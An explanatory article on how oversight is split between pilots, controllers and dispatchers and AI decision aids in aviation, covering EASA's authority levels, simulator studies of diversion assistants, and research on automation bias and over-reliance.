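# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI in aviation, and when pilots should defer to validated systems

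## What is the difference between a pilot in the loop and a pilot on the loop?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of dividing decisions between a person and a machine. In aviation the person is usually a pilot, but may also be an air traffic controller or an airline dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from the ground. The machine may range from an ordinary autopilot to a program that learned its task from recorded data. Manufacturers have begun to bring learned programs to regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and equipment in Europe, sorts these programs largely by how much they may decide on their own.

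Suppose a twin-engine airliner loses oil pressure in one engine over a thinly populated region. The crew shuts the engine down and must divert, or land somewhere other than the planned destination. The nearest airport has a short runway and a strong crosswind. Another, forty minutes farther on, has a long runway and good weather. A computer could help with this choice in different ways. It could list the airports within reach, with their distance, runway length and weather, and leave the choice to the pilot. It could pick the farther airport, draw the route and wait for the pilot to press a button. Or it could pick that airport and turn the aircraft towards it, while the pilot watches and can stop the turn.

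With the list and the proposal, the pilot is in the loop because the system's output has no effect until a person decides on it. With the automatic turn, the pilot is on the loop because the system decides and acts while a person monitors and can intervene. The difference is clear when the pilot does nothing. The aircraft diverts if the pilot is on the loop, but if the pilot is in the loop it continues on its old route with one engine out, which is not a safe default. A system that shows its choice and then turns after thirty seconds of silence is therefore human-on-the-loop, even if its screen looks like a request for permission.

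AI systems for the cockpit have reached at least the demonstration stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports demonstrations of them in Cologne as EASA moves toward domain-specific requirements.

The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, define the same terms differently. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. The guidelines add a third term, human-in-command, for the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. In an airline, that power lies mostly with the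 managers who decide whether to install a diversion system on the fleet, and perhaps with a captain who may leave it switched off.

Under the expert group's guidelines, a person is in the loop if they can intervene in each decision cycle. A stricter test is whether the system must have a person's approval before it acts. A computer that turns the aircraft but lets the pilot cancel any turn could arguably pass the first test, but it would fail the stricter one. The stricter test is more useful for cockpits because noticing a turn and stopping it is a different job from approving it beforehand.

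Military usage is closer to the strict sense. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that a person has selected, while one with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself under a supervisor who can stop it. Neither term covers the design stage. Aviation researchers also run "human-in-the-loop simulations", but the phrase means only that real pilots or controllers took part in the test instead of software models of them. The system being tested may have any level of authority, including full authority.

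### Which part of the job the machine does

"The system decides" is a rough description, because much has happened before anyone picks an airport. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, three researchers on human factors, split the work into four functions in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and EASA later built its own scale on their scheme. The functions follow the stages in which people process information:

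- acquiring information: sensing and recording it, such as the oil pressure, the weather reports and the aircraft's position;
- analysing information: drawing inferences from it, such as the fuel left on arrival or the landing distance on a wet runway;
- deciding: selecting one of the alternatives;
- acting: carrying out the choice, here by entering the new route and turning.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The list of airports automates most of the work of acquiring and analysing information, and leaves the crew to decide and act. The proposal also automates part of the decision, and the automatic turn automates all four functions.

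For decision-making, the three researchers reproduced a ten-step scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s. Near the bottom, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, and higher up it suggests one. At step five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The pilot moves from in the loop to on the loop between these two steps. At the top, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

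The split into functions also shows that a machine can heavily influence a decision it has no power to make, which the loop terms obscure. A computer that only lists possible airports has already chosen which weather report to use and estimated how much fuel the detour will burn, and the crew may never consider an airport that it left off.

None of this depends on how engineers built the machine. A conventional autopilot holds an altitude by following rules that engineers wrote, and a reviewer can trace its behaviour to a written requirement. A trained model instead learns its behaviour from examples. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that performance therefore depends heavily on the data, that engineers may be unable to describe the behaviour fully through requirements as they do for conventional software, and that a change in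 operating context can disrupt the system. A trained model need not keep learning in flight. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval.

Whether a system uses a trained model doesn't determine how much authority it has. A trained model might only suggest a radio frequency, while a conventional autopilot corrects the aircraft's altitude without the pilot's approval for each correction. An airline pilot today is already on the loop for holding altitude and in the loop for choosing where to divert, sometimes in the same minute.

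### EASA's levels and the authority they leave to the human

EASA set out its scale in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance ahead of formal rules. The scale is based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. Authority in this sense is separate from competence. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) gives air taxis as an example. A vehicle may be able to calculate routes, but that does not settle who gave it the authority to choose a new one in mid-air.

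The table follows Issue 02, except for Level 0, which EASA added later. The examples are EASA's own where it gives any.

| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Untouched | Background processing of data |
| 1A, augmentation | Supports the acquiring and analysing of information | Full | Sorting incoming information, or predicting from it |
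| 1B, assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot confirms or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | *Directed* decision and automatic action | Full | Continuing an automatic landing at decision height, where the pilot may still go around |
| 2B, collaboration | *Supervised* automatic decision and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot |
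| 3A, safeguarded | *Safeguarded* automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised | *Non-supervised* automatic decision and action | None, as no end user takes part | None given |

The words in italics come from EASA's further division of the four-function scheme. An earlier European research project, HARVIS, had separated functions in which the machine supports a person from functions that it performs automatically. EASA then divided the automatic functions by how far a person can still oversee and override them. In a *directed* system, the person can actively monitor the machine's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. In a *supervised* system, the person can still intervene in every action, but the machine makes some decisions relatively independently, and the two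 keep a shared picture of the situation. In a *safeguarded* system, the person oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it. A *non-supervised* system has nobody to override it.

Levels 2A and 2B also differ in how tasks are assigned. In cooperation (2A), the designers fix in advance which tasks the machine performs in each phase of flight. In collaboration (2B), the person and machine can reassign tasks during the flight, so EASA treats communication as essential to 2B but not to 2A.

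An applicant has to give the whole system one level, the highest it reaches at full capability, and to assume the higher level when in doubt. That level stays the same in every phase of flight, whereas on older automation scales a system could move up and down during operation. Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so an ordinary autopilot has none.

EASA published a Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The revision largely keeps the scale. According to EASA (2026), the new issue explores Level 3, where the end user may be remotely present or not present at all, and covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons over an explicit store of knowledge. The scale EASA presented to the Asia-Pacific directors includes Level 0, called "non-decisional information automation". A blog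 post on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), lists the same sub-levels from 1A to 3B and distinguishes Level 0 from Level 1 by whether a user deals with the system directly.

The same post describes two kinds of oversight that the draft adds for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate technical system imitates a watchful human. If the final text keeps this wording, "oversight" in EASA documents will no longer always mean oversight by a person, and readers will have to check which kind is meant.

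### Where the loop terms fit the scale badly

The lowest and highest levels are easy to match to these terms. At Levels 1A and 1B the pilot is in the loop, because the machine has no authority to decide. Neither term applies at Level 0, which involves no decision, or at Level 3B, which has no pilot. At Level 2B the pilot is mostly on the loop, at least for the tasks the virtual co-pilot is handling at the time.

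EASA's Level 2A includes both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems, so the label alone does not identify which kind a system is. A system that carries out a course of action automatically after the pilot has made the decision, such as an assistant that sets up the aircraft for the approach, is human-in-the-loop. An automatic landing that continues at decision height unless the pilot chooses to go around is human-on-the-loop. The line between Levels 1B and 2A can also be unclear. In the diversion proposal, if the pilot accepts the airport and then flies there, the system is at 1B. If the pilot accepts and the system makes the turn, it looks like 2A, but that is hard to reconcile with EASA's remark that automatic action can occur at Level 1 and has no bearing on the classification.

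EASA's use of the word "full" is also odd. It credits the human with full authority at 2A because the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Yet EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without approval, and a system that continues a landing unless someone stops it has made such a decision. "Full" seems to mean that the pilot can always take the decision back. The pilot loses little authority if they have the time and information to do so, but has rather less than the table suggests if they lack either.

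Level 3A counts as human-on-the-loop only in a limited sense, because the person can intervene but waits for an alert before doing so, and may be looking after several aircraft. Even EASA uses "in the loop" loosely, since it distinguishes 3A from 3B by whether an end user is present "in the loop of operations".

Some of the mismatch arises because an EASA level describes the most a system can do, while the loop terms describe how a single decision is made. A system classified at 2B may spend most of a flight making suggestions that the pilot accepts or refuses, and the pilot is in the loop for each of them.

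### Deference and authority

The levels describe what the machine may do, not what the pilot does with its advice. Suppose the screen shows the proposal to fly to the farther airport, and the captain must press a button to accept it. One captain works out the fuel, checks the weather at both airports and settles on the farther one before comparing that choice with the proposal. Another reads the name of the airport and presses the button. The system has no authority in either cockpit, but only the second captain deferred to it, in the sense of following its guidance without first working out an answer.

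When the system turns the aircraft by itself, a pilot on the loop can still check the fuel and weather as the turn begins and be ready to cancel it, or can let it happen. Deference may be harder to see here, since neither the pilot who checks nor the one who defers has to press anything.

Much of the argument about AI in the cockpit concerns only who has authority. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' organisations, insists that human operators remain the sole decision-making authority. It cautions against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out the automatic turn. It would not stop a crew from accepting every proposal unread, though the association also asks for transparent systems whose reliability crews can judge. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific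 directors says that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

In the same paper, EASA comes close to a principle for deference when it discusses AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning applies to AI advice to pilots, although EASA did not write it for that case. A pilot who defers to a system removes an independent check, so the evidence for the system needs to be stronger.

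Sometimes the rules require pilots to defer. When collision-avoidance equipment issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off, the pilot usually flies the manoeuvre by hand, but procedures leave almost no discretion over which manoeuvre to fly. Of the four functions, the pilot keeps acting but loses most of deciding, so flying by hand is poor evidence that the pilot chose the manoeuvre. This is still human-in-the-loop by the strict test, because nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls.

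A captain's "final authority", a phrase from aviation law, is separate from being in or on the loop. It gives the captain the last word on the conduct of the flight, over the first officer and the dispatcher, and in an emergency it allows the captain to depart from the ordinary rules. The captain also answers for the result. A captain can exercise this authority by accepting advice, so it is compatible with a great deal of deference. EASA holds that at Level 2 the human stays accountable even where the system has received part of the authority to decide. For Level 3 the agency says only that the transfer of authority will need specific consideration. In practice, the value of the last word depends on whether the captain learns of the system's choice early enough to change it. EASA suggests that authorities ask anyone proposing an AI system, among other questions, whether the human role it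 assumes is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

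## How can pilots, dispatchers and an AI system share a decision?

A crew decides to divert in several steps, and an AI system can contribute at any of them. Many airlines train pilots to use a sequence called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause to think before the crew commits to a decision.

In the earlier example of a twin-engine airliner with one engine shut down, someone first has to notice the problem. Aircraft already warn crews about low oil pressure, so a new system would probably add more with problems that build slowly, such as a storm approaching the destination. It might also help a pilot who is too startled to take in a warning. HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, built a prototype called FOCUS for that case. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), FOCUS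 detects startle from signs such as heart rate and skin conductance, compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure calls for attention, and highlights the instrument the pilot has missed. *FOCUS*, a paper on the prototype, reports a trial with five professional pilots in an A320 simulator. Five pilots are enough to show whether such a tool is usable, but too few to estimate reliably how often it would highlight the wrong thing.

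The crew next gathers information on weather, runway lengths, fuel, closed runways and perhaps the airline's preferences. Pilots currently collect this from several tools, and a system can put it in one table. It can also remove airports whose runways are too short. The crew then weighs the nearer airport's short runway and crosswind against another forty minutes on one engine. US airline rules tell the captain of a twin-engine aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport in flying time, so the choice depends largely on whether the nearer one counts as suitable. A system can calculate the landing distance there, score every airport, or recommend one. After the turn, it can keep checking the wind and fuel, which a busy crew could easily neglect.

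Designs differ mainly in which of these steps the system helps with first. If it starts with the choice, by recommending an airport that the pilot may accept, change or reject, the pilot sees the airport's name before forming an opinion. The pilot then starts from that answer and looks for something wrong with it, which researchers call backward reasoning. If the system starts by providing facts, the pilot can reason forward from them to an answer.

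| Design | Who puts forward an airport first | What the pilot must check | When the checking happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | The system | The facts behind it, and anything the system left out | After the emergency begins |
| Ranked options with trade-offs | The system, with several | The same, and whether the ranking fits the pilot's priorities | After the emergency begins, with more to compare |
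| Continuous support | The pilot | Whether the marked problems matter, and what the system does not mark | Partly in cruise, before a choice is due |
| Criticism of the pilot's plan | The pilot | Whether each objection holds | After the pilot has chosen |
| Goals stated by the pilot | The system, once the pilot has named a priority | Whether the result fits the goal, and what it costs in other respects | After the list appears |

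### A test of recommendations and continuous support

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared ranked options with continuous support. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and the median pilot had 2,500 flight hours. Each sat alone at an A320 simulator with a tablet beside it, and eight pilots used each of four versions of the tablet's software:

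- The plain version had a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Pilots opened it only in an emergency.
- The recommendation version sorted the same table by score and marked up to three airports as recommendations. Yellow and red showed where an airport barely met a criterion or missed it, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- The continuous version never recommended an airport. It ran during normal flight and coloured possible problems, such as a wet runway. When the pilot entered the type of emergency, the colours changed to suit: 16 knots of crosswind might pass unmarked on an ordinary day but not with an engine out.
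- The combined version coloured problems in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

The scores came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so the experiment did not test a trained model. But the formula weighed so many criteria that a pilot could hardly trace why one airport scored highest.

Every pilot faced three emergencies: an engine failure during the climb out of Geneva towards London, a passenger with symptoms of a heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there. In the Hamburg case, the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not account for traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had run out of space. The researchers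 had told the pilots beforehand that the software used only the information in the table.

Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. One of eight did so with the plain version, four with continuous support, and three with the combined version.

The rise from one to six is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02, one-sided test), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 39 for the sixfold increase in risk. Neither of the smaller increases was statistically significant. The difference between six pilots and three is also too small to establish that the combined version is safer than recommendations alone (p of about 0.16 on the same test).

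How the pilots came to choose Hanover is more informative than the counts. All eight in the recommendation group also considered airports they had picked out themselves, so most of them did not simply defer to the software. Instead, the recommendations seem to have influenced how they compared the airports. Only two pilots in that group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think independently.

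Colours alone could also sway a pilot. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the mark hard to ignore even though they judged the runway perfectly usable. A pilot with the continuous version, which recommended nothing, said she had looked at Hanover because, with that colour, "it doesn't look so good". Continuous support leaves the choice to the pilot, but someone still has to decide which conditions the software should mark in red.

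The other two emergencies provide little evidence about reliance on wrong advice. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle after the engine failure and 31 chose Casablanca for the sick passenger, as the software recommended, but nearly all the pilots who had no recommendation made the same choices.

The speed results go against the usual argument for recommendations. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain version. The average saving was 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 with the combined version. Only the last two savings were significant at the 5% level, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. With the sick passenger, pilots using the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though that result is weak (p = 0.07). Over Hamburg,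 where there was no time pressure, the versions made no detectable difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result in the medical case to preparation. Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without having prepared had to verify it first. Timing started only when a pilot called up the software or entered the emergency, so preparation time was not counted. That seems fair for a crew with time to spare in cruise, but less so for a crew that is busy before the failure.

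The pilots' preparation also became outdated. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and the aircraft had moved by then, so the pilots had to work out their position again. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, and that plan didn't help them find a convenient airport near the destination.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was seeing a lot of information at once, which even the plain version offered. Seventeen liked or wanted recommendations, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot expected that he would question the computer and want to decide for himself while still using everything, and said "then you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

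Each pilot worked alone, lacked some of their usual tools and did not have to fly the diversion they announced. On an airliner, a second pilot might have asked about the traffic at Hanover, or might have looked at the same red mark and agreed with the first.

### Stating a goal before seeing an answer

A pilot could set the system's priorities instead of judging them afterward. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner partly allows this. Without being prompted, it lists four possible diversions, each with a risk rating and the factors behind it, such as weather and fuel. The pilot can then use sliders to change how much each factor counts and ask for a new list.

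In a test supported by NASA, twelve airline pilots each flew six short emergencies in a Boeing 737 simulator. In three of the emergencies, they had the factors, the sliders and an electronic checklist. In the other three, they saw only the four airports and used paper checklists. Pilots took nearly the same time to resolve an emergency in both conditions, and they rated their workload nearly the same. Five pilots never touched the sliders, and two more used them in only one emergency. In the most severe events, four pilots rejected every recommendation with the full display, and three did so with the airports alone.

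Pilots had little training on the sliders, which may partly explain why they neglected them. Adjusting weights is also an unnatural task during an emergency such as a wheel-well fire. NASA had earlier tried similar tools with people on the ground who helped crews divert. They reported less workload and more confidence in the recommendations, but took longer to send revised flight plans to the aircraft, even when they had changed nothing.

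HAIKU's diversion assistant, COMBI, needs less input from the pilot, who ranks three goals, or "intentions": passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilot's own "cognitive comfort" (roughly, mental ease). In 2024, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed a mock-up to six airline pilots who averaged about 9,000 flight hours (*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*). The pilots worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather with three variants of the assistant. One offered three routes that put the pilot's main goal first. Another offered a single route when the threat was minor. The third offered two routes, one that spread the loss evenly over the remaining goals and one that weighed the loss against the gain.

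The researchers had expected the variants with a larger role for the machine to improve decisions. The pilots rated the three-route variant most useful and the single-route variant least, though all scored above 5 out of 10. The researchers observed that pilots decided fastest with the single route, though they did not time the decisions, and they suspected that some pilots accepted the route just because it was offered. Hentati and colleagues assign the variants to EASA's levels 1B, 2A and 2B, but in all of them the new route entered the flight computer only at the pilot's request, so the pilot stayed in the loop.

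COMBI's designers left safety off its list of goals because they treat it as settled. A grey bar locked at 100% indicates to the crew that every proposed route is safe. This is sensible for a detour around a storm. But with an engine out, the crew's hardest question is how much margin a short runway leaves, and the bar gives them no way to check that. They would have to defer to the system on the most important point, even though they could still negotiate with it about comfort.

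Claims about how much time such assistants save should be treated with caution. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says that COMBI takes less than a minute to find up to three airports, while a crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable one. But that minute covers only the calculation, and the crew must still read the results, question them and choose. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), eleven of fourteen pilots who tried another diversion assistant said it helped them decide faster, according to DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025). Their opinion is useful, but the additional tools in the NASA-supported test saved no time when researchers measured it.

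### Letting the pilot choose first

Several pilots in the German simulator study proposed that a system should withhold its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One captain compared this with how he treats a first officer. He asks which airport the first officer would choose before naming his own, because otherwise the first officer will probably agree with him and the crew will lose the benefit of a second opinion.

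The system would then check the pilot's plan and raise objections, for example that the crosswind exceeds the limit with one engine. The pilot should be able to check an objection more quickly than a whole recommendation, because they already know the situation and have one point to settle. Some support comes from experiments outside aviation, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. However, people disliked this arrangement and had no help while deciding, when they may have needed it most.

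The evidence from cockpits is little more than an anecdote. One pilot in the study edited the criteria to try to make the software recommend the airport he favoured. When that failed, he began to reconsider. Software that critiques a pilot's choice is also limited by its data. Software without traffic information would not have flagged a problem with Hanover, and some pilots in the study treated the absence of coloured marks as confirmation of their choice. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence.

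### When the machine acts unless someone objects

HAIKU gave its AI more authority in the control tower than in the cockpit. Its Intelligent Sequence Assistant puts arriving and departing aircraft in order for a single runway and shows each one's place as a number on the controller's screen. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, the gap for a departure may close. The assistant then proposes moving the landing ahead of the take-off, and implements the change after a short time if the controller does nothing.

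This makes the controller a human on the loop, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes the assistant as giving advice. The controller has to notice the new number, judge the new order and object before time runs out. The assistant will explain a change on request, but reading the explanation takes up some of that short time.

Another way to share the work is to divide the tasks. DLR's four-year LOKI project developed a digital controller that agrees with a human controller on which tasks each will handle. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the pair managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the current maximum for a sector of airspace. This result concerns capacity, and a safety case would also need to show what happens if the digital controller stops working and one person is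 left to handle all that traffic.

### The dispatcher as a second decision-maker

US airlines have a formal arrangement for sharing decisions that is much older than AI. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, the captain and the dispatcher of a scheduled flight are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing it. Both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can proceed safely, so either can refuse. After take-off the dispatcher follows the flight and passes on information that affects its safety, but in an emergency the captain decides.

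Requiring a second person to approve a decision protects the flight best when that person knows something the first does not. A dispatcher watching a whole fleet, for example, might see a dozen aircraft heading for Hanover. But in the simulated Hamburg closure, pilots who asked what their company preferred heard a list that included Hanover, the scenario's trap, so asking did not protect them. Software can create a similar problem if the captain and dispatcher both rely on a route from the same program, because both approvals then depend on the same calculation.

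Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, a program from Air Space Intelligence, for several years. It predicts weather and congestion and recommends routes, mainly to dispatchers. If a dispatcher is planning a flight from Seattle to New York, for example, Flyways might recommend a route around a storm over Minnesota. The dispatcher can accept, change or reject the route, so a human remains in the loop.

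World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021) gives the companies' own figures from a six-month trial of the Flyways AI system. Flyways found opportunities to save distance and fuel on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers evaluated and accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights had one recommendation, about a fifth of all mainline flights followed a route Flyways proposed.

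An acceptance rate of 32% is evidence that dispatchers were not approving everything, but it doesn't show appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Some of the routes they didn't accept may have been turbulent or impractical, and others may have been good but nobody had time to evaluate them. To tell these apart, the airline would have to record why dispatchers turned down each route and work out afterwards how the flight would have gone.

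Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* reports that the Flyways trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel, at a time when the pandemic had cut traffic. Fortune (2021) reported that the airline extended Flyways to all its flights in the lower 48 states in 2021. Its dispatchers were still using Flyways in August 2026 to compare options and try out ideas before picking a route, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

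Two developments may make the dispatcher's and the captain's checks less independent. Alaska Airlines now describes the recommendations as being for dispatchers and pilots, so both may start from the same proposal. OPB also reports that the FAA has chosen Air Space Intelligence for its overhaul of the national airspace. Shared software could keep airlines from planning routes that controllers will refuse, but it could also lead the airline and the traffic managers to miss the same problems.

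Dispatchers have an easier task than a crew with a failed engine. They can compare routes before departure, and wrongly refusing a good one usually wastes only some fuel. Their record with Flyways is therefore weak evidence of how pilots would treat a recommendation in an emergency.

### What an explanation must contain to be usable in seconds

EASA asks that people receive understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, DLR, 2026) likewise describes explanations that let users such as pilots understand how the AI calculated its results.

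Pilots seem to care more about what the software's figures include than about how it reasons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three pilots wondered why the software gave a certain recommendation, and four wondered how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know what its evaluations took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, whether the landing distance allowed for the failed engine, and whether the flying time included the approach. A pilot who doesn't know this can't use the figures, however well the software explains its reasoning.

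A usable explanation of the choice between the two airports might therefore fit on one line. It would give the deciding fact (the nearer runway is too short at this weight with this wind), the margin at the recommended airport (fifty minutes of fuel beyond the final reserve) and anything the system has not considered (traffic at the airport). A pilot can't check a score of 87 out of 100, but can check the wind against the latest report and ask a controller about the traffic.

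Designers are most likely to leave out any mention of what the system has not considered, though the Hamburg case suggests that this may be the most valuable part to include. The pilots had heard in a briefing that the software ignored anything outside its table, but most of those who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A note beside Hanover's name when they were choosing might have worked better. Nobody tested that, and a note that appears every time could become as easy to ignore as the briefing.

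When the system changes its recommendation during a flight, the crew needs to know what prompted the change. HAIKU's tower assistant explains such changes well. It can report to the controller that the take-off gap has closed because the arriving aircraft sped up. The controller can confirm this by looking at the traffic, without understanding the neural network that produced the sequence.

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow bad advice, so a rise in trust is a poor sign that an explanation works. A better sign is that people can judge whether their trust is appropriate. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) reports that in DLR's work on its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which helps crews choose routes and alternate airports, more transparency helped pilots make this judgment but did not necessarily raise their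 trust.

Crews can also become familiar with some of the system's information before an emergency. Nine pilots in the German simulator study said that continuous support in normal flight helped them get to know the system and the situation around them. For example, a pilot who learns during a quiet cruise that the fuel figure already includes the reserve does not have to ask when an engine fails.

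## When do pilots rely on advice too much or too little?

Requiring a pilot's approval before a system acts protects a flight only if the pilot refuses wrong advice more often than right advice. A captain who accepts every diversion the system proposes adds no protection, and one who often turns down good proposals may do worse than a captain who accepts them all.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as relying on automation when that is unwarranted, and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust has to match capability for particular functions at particular moments. In the simulated Hamburg closure, a pilot could rightly trust the software's fuel figures and still be misled by its ranking of airports.

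### Following a false fire message

The best-known test of misuse in cockpits comes from *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. In it, 25 professional pilots of highly automated airliners flew a simulator in which automated functions sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not carrying out a new altitude or heading correctly. On average, the pilots missed a little over half of these failures. Researchers call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the automation didn't report it.

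A commission error is the opposite. The person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. To test for this, experimenters had the simulator announce a nonexistent engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that they had five other indicators of an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

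Airlines train pilots to act quickly on a fire warning, so the shutdowns alone might only reflect good training. But in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire, and that it would be safer to reduce power while they investigated. Some also remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A crew's report that it checked for other signs is therefore weak evidence that it did.

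The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, but with 25 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable.

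### How much a human check was worth

The pilot experiment had no group flying without the automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, included that comparison, but tested students rather than pilots. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

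Over 100 events, the aid failed to alert the students six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

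The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored almost the same. On average, students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's twelve mistakes but responded incorrectly to about five of the 88 events it got right, a net gain of less than one event in 100.

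When asked, the students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, when the true figure was 94% for each. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. A questionnaire about trust could easily have missed the problem, because students who underrated the aid's accuracy were following it anyway.

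The effect could be weaker or stronger in a real cockpit than in this laboratory. Professional pilots know their instruments better than the study's participants did and have far more to lose. But the aid in the study failed on 12% of events, and pilots whose equipment almost never fails get little practice at catching failures.

Airliners also have a second pilot. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate other cockpit duties. A related NASA simulation found the same errors in two-person crews of pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. So a second person doesn't eliminate automation bias, but these experiments don't show how much a trained first officer reduces it.

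Evidence on assistants built on language models comes mainly from other professions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. Half the doctors received advice from the model that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 14 percentage points lower than the doctors who received sound advice, even though all of the doctors had taken a course in using AI. The doctors could take minutes over each case and had no aircraft to fly, so a busy crew may find it even harder to catch bad advice.

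### Why most alerts from a good system can be false

Disuse often begins with false alarms, and even a very accurate system can produce more of them than true alerts. Suppose a hazard occurs on 1 flight in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99.9% of these hazards but raises a false alarm on 1 flight in 10,000. The system would produce about ten false alarms for every true alert.

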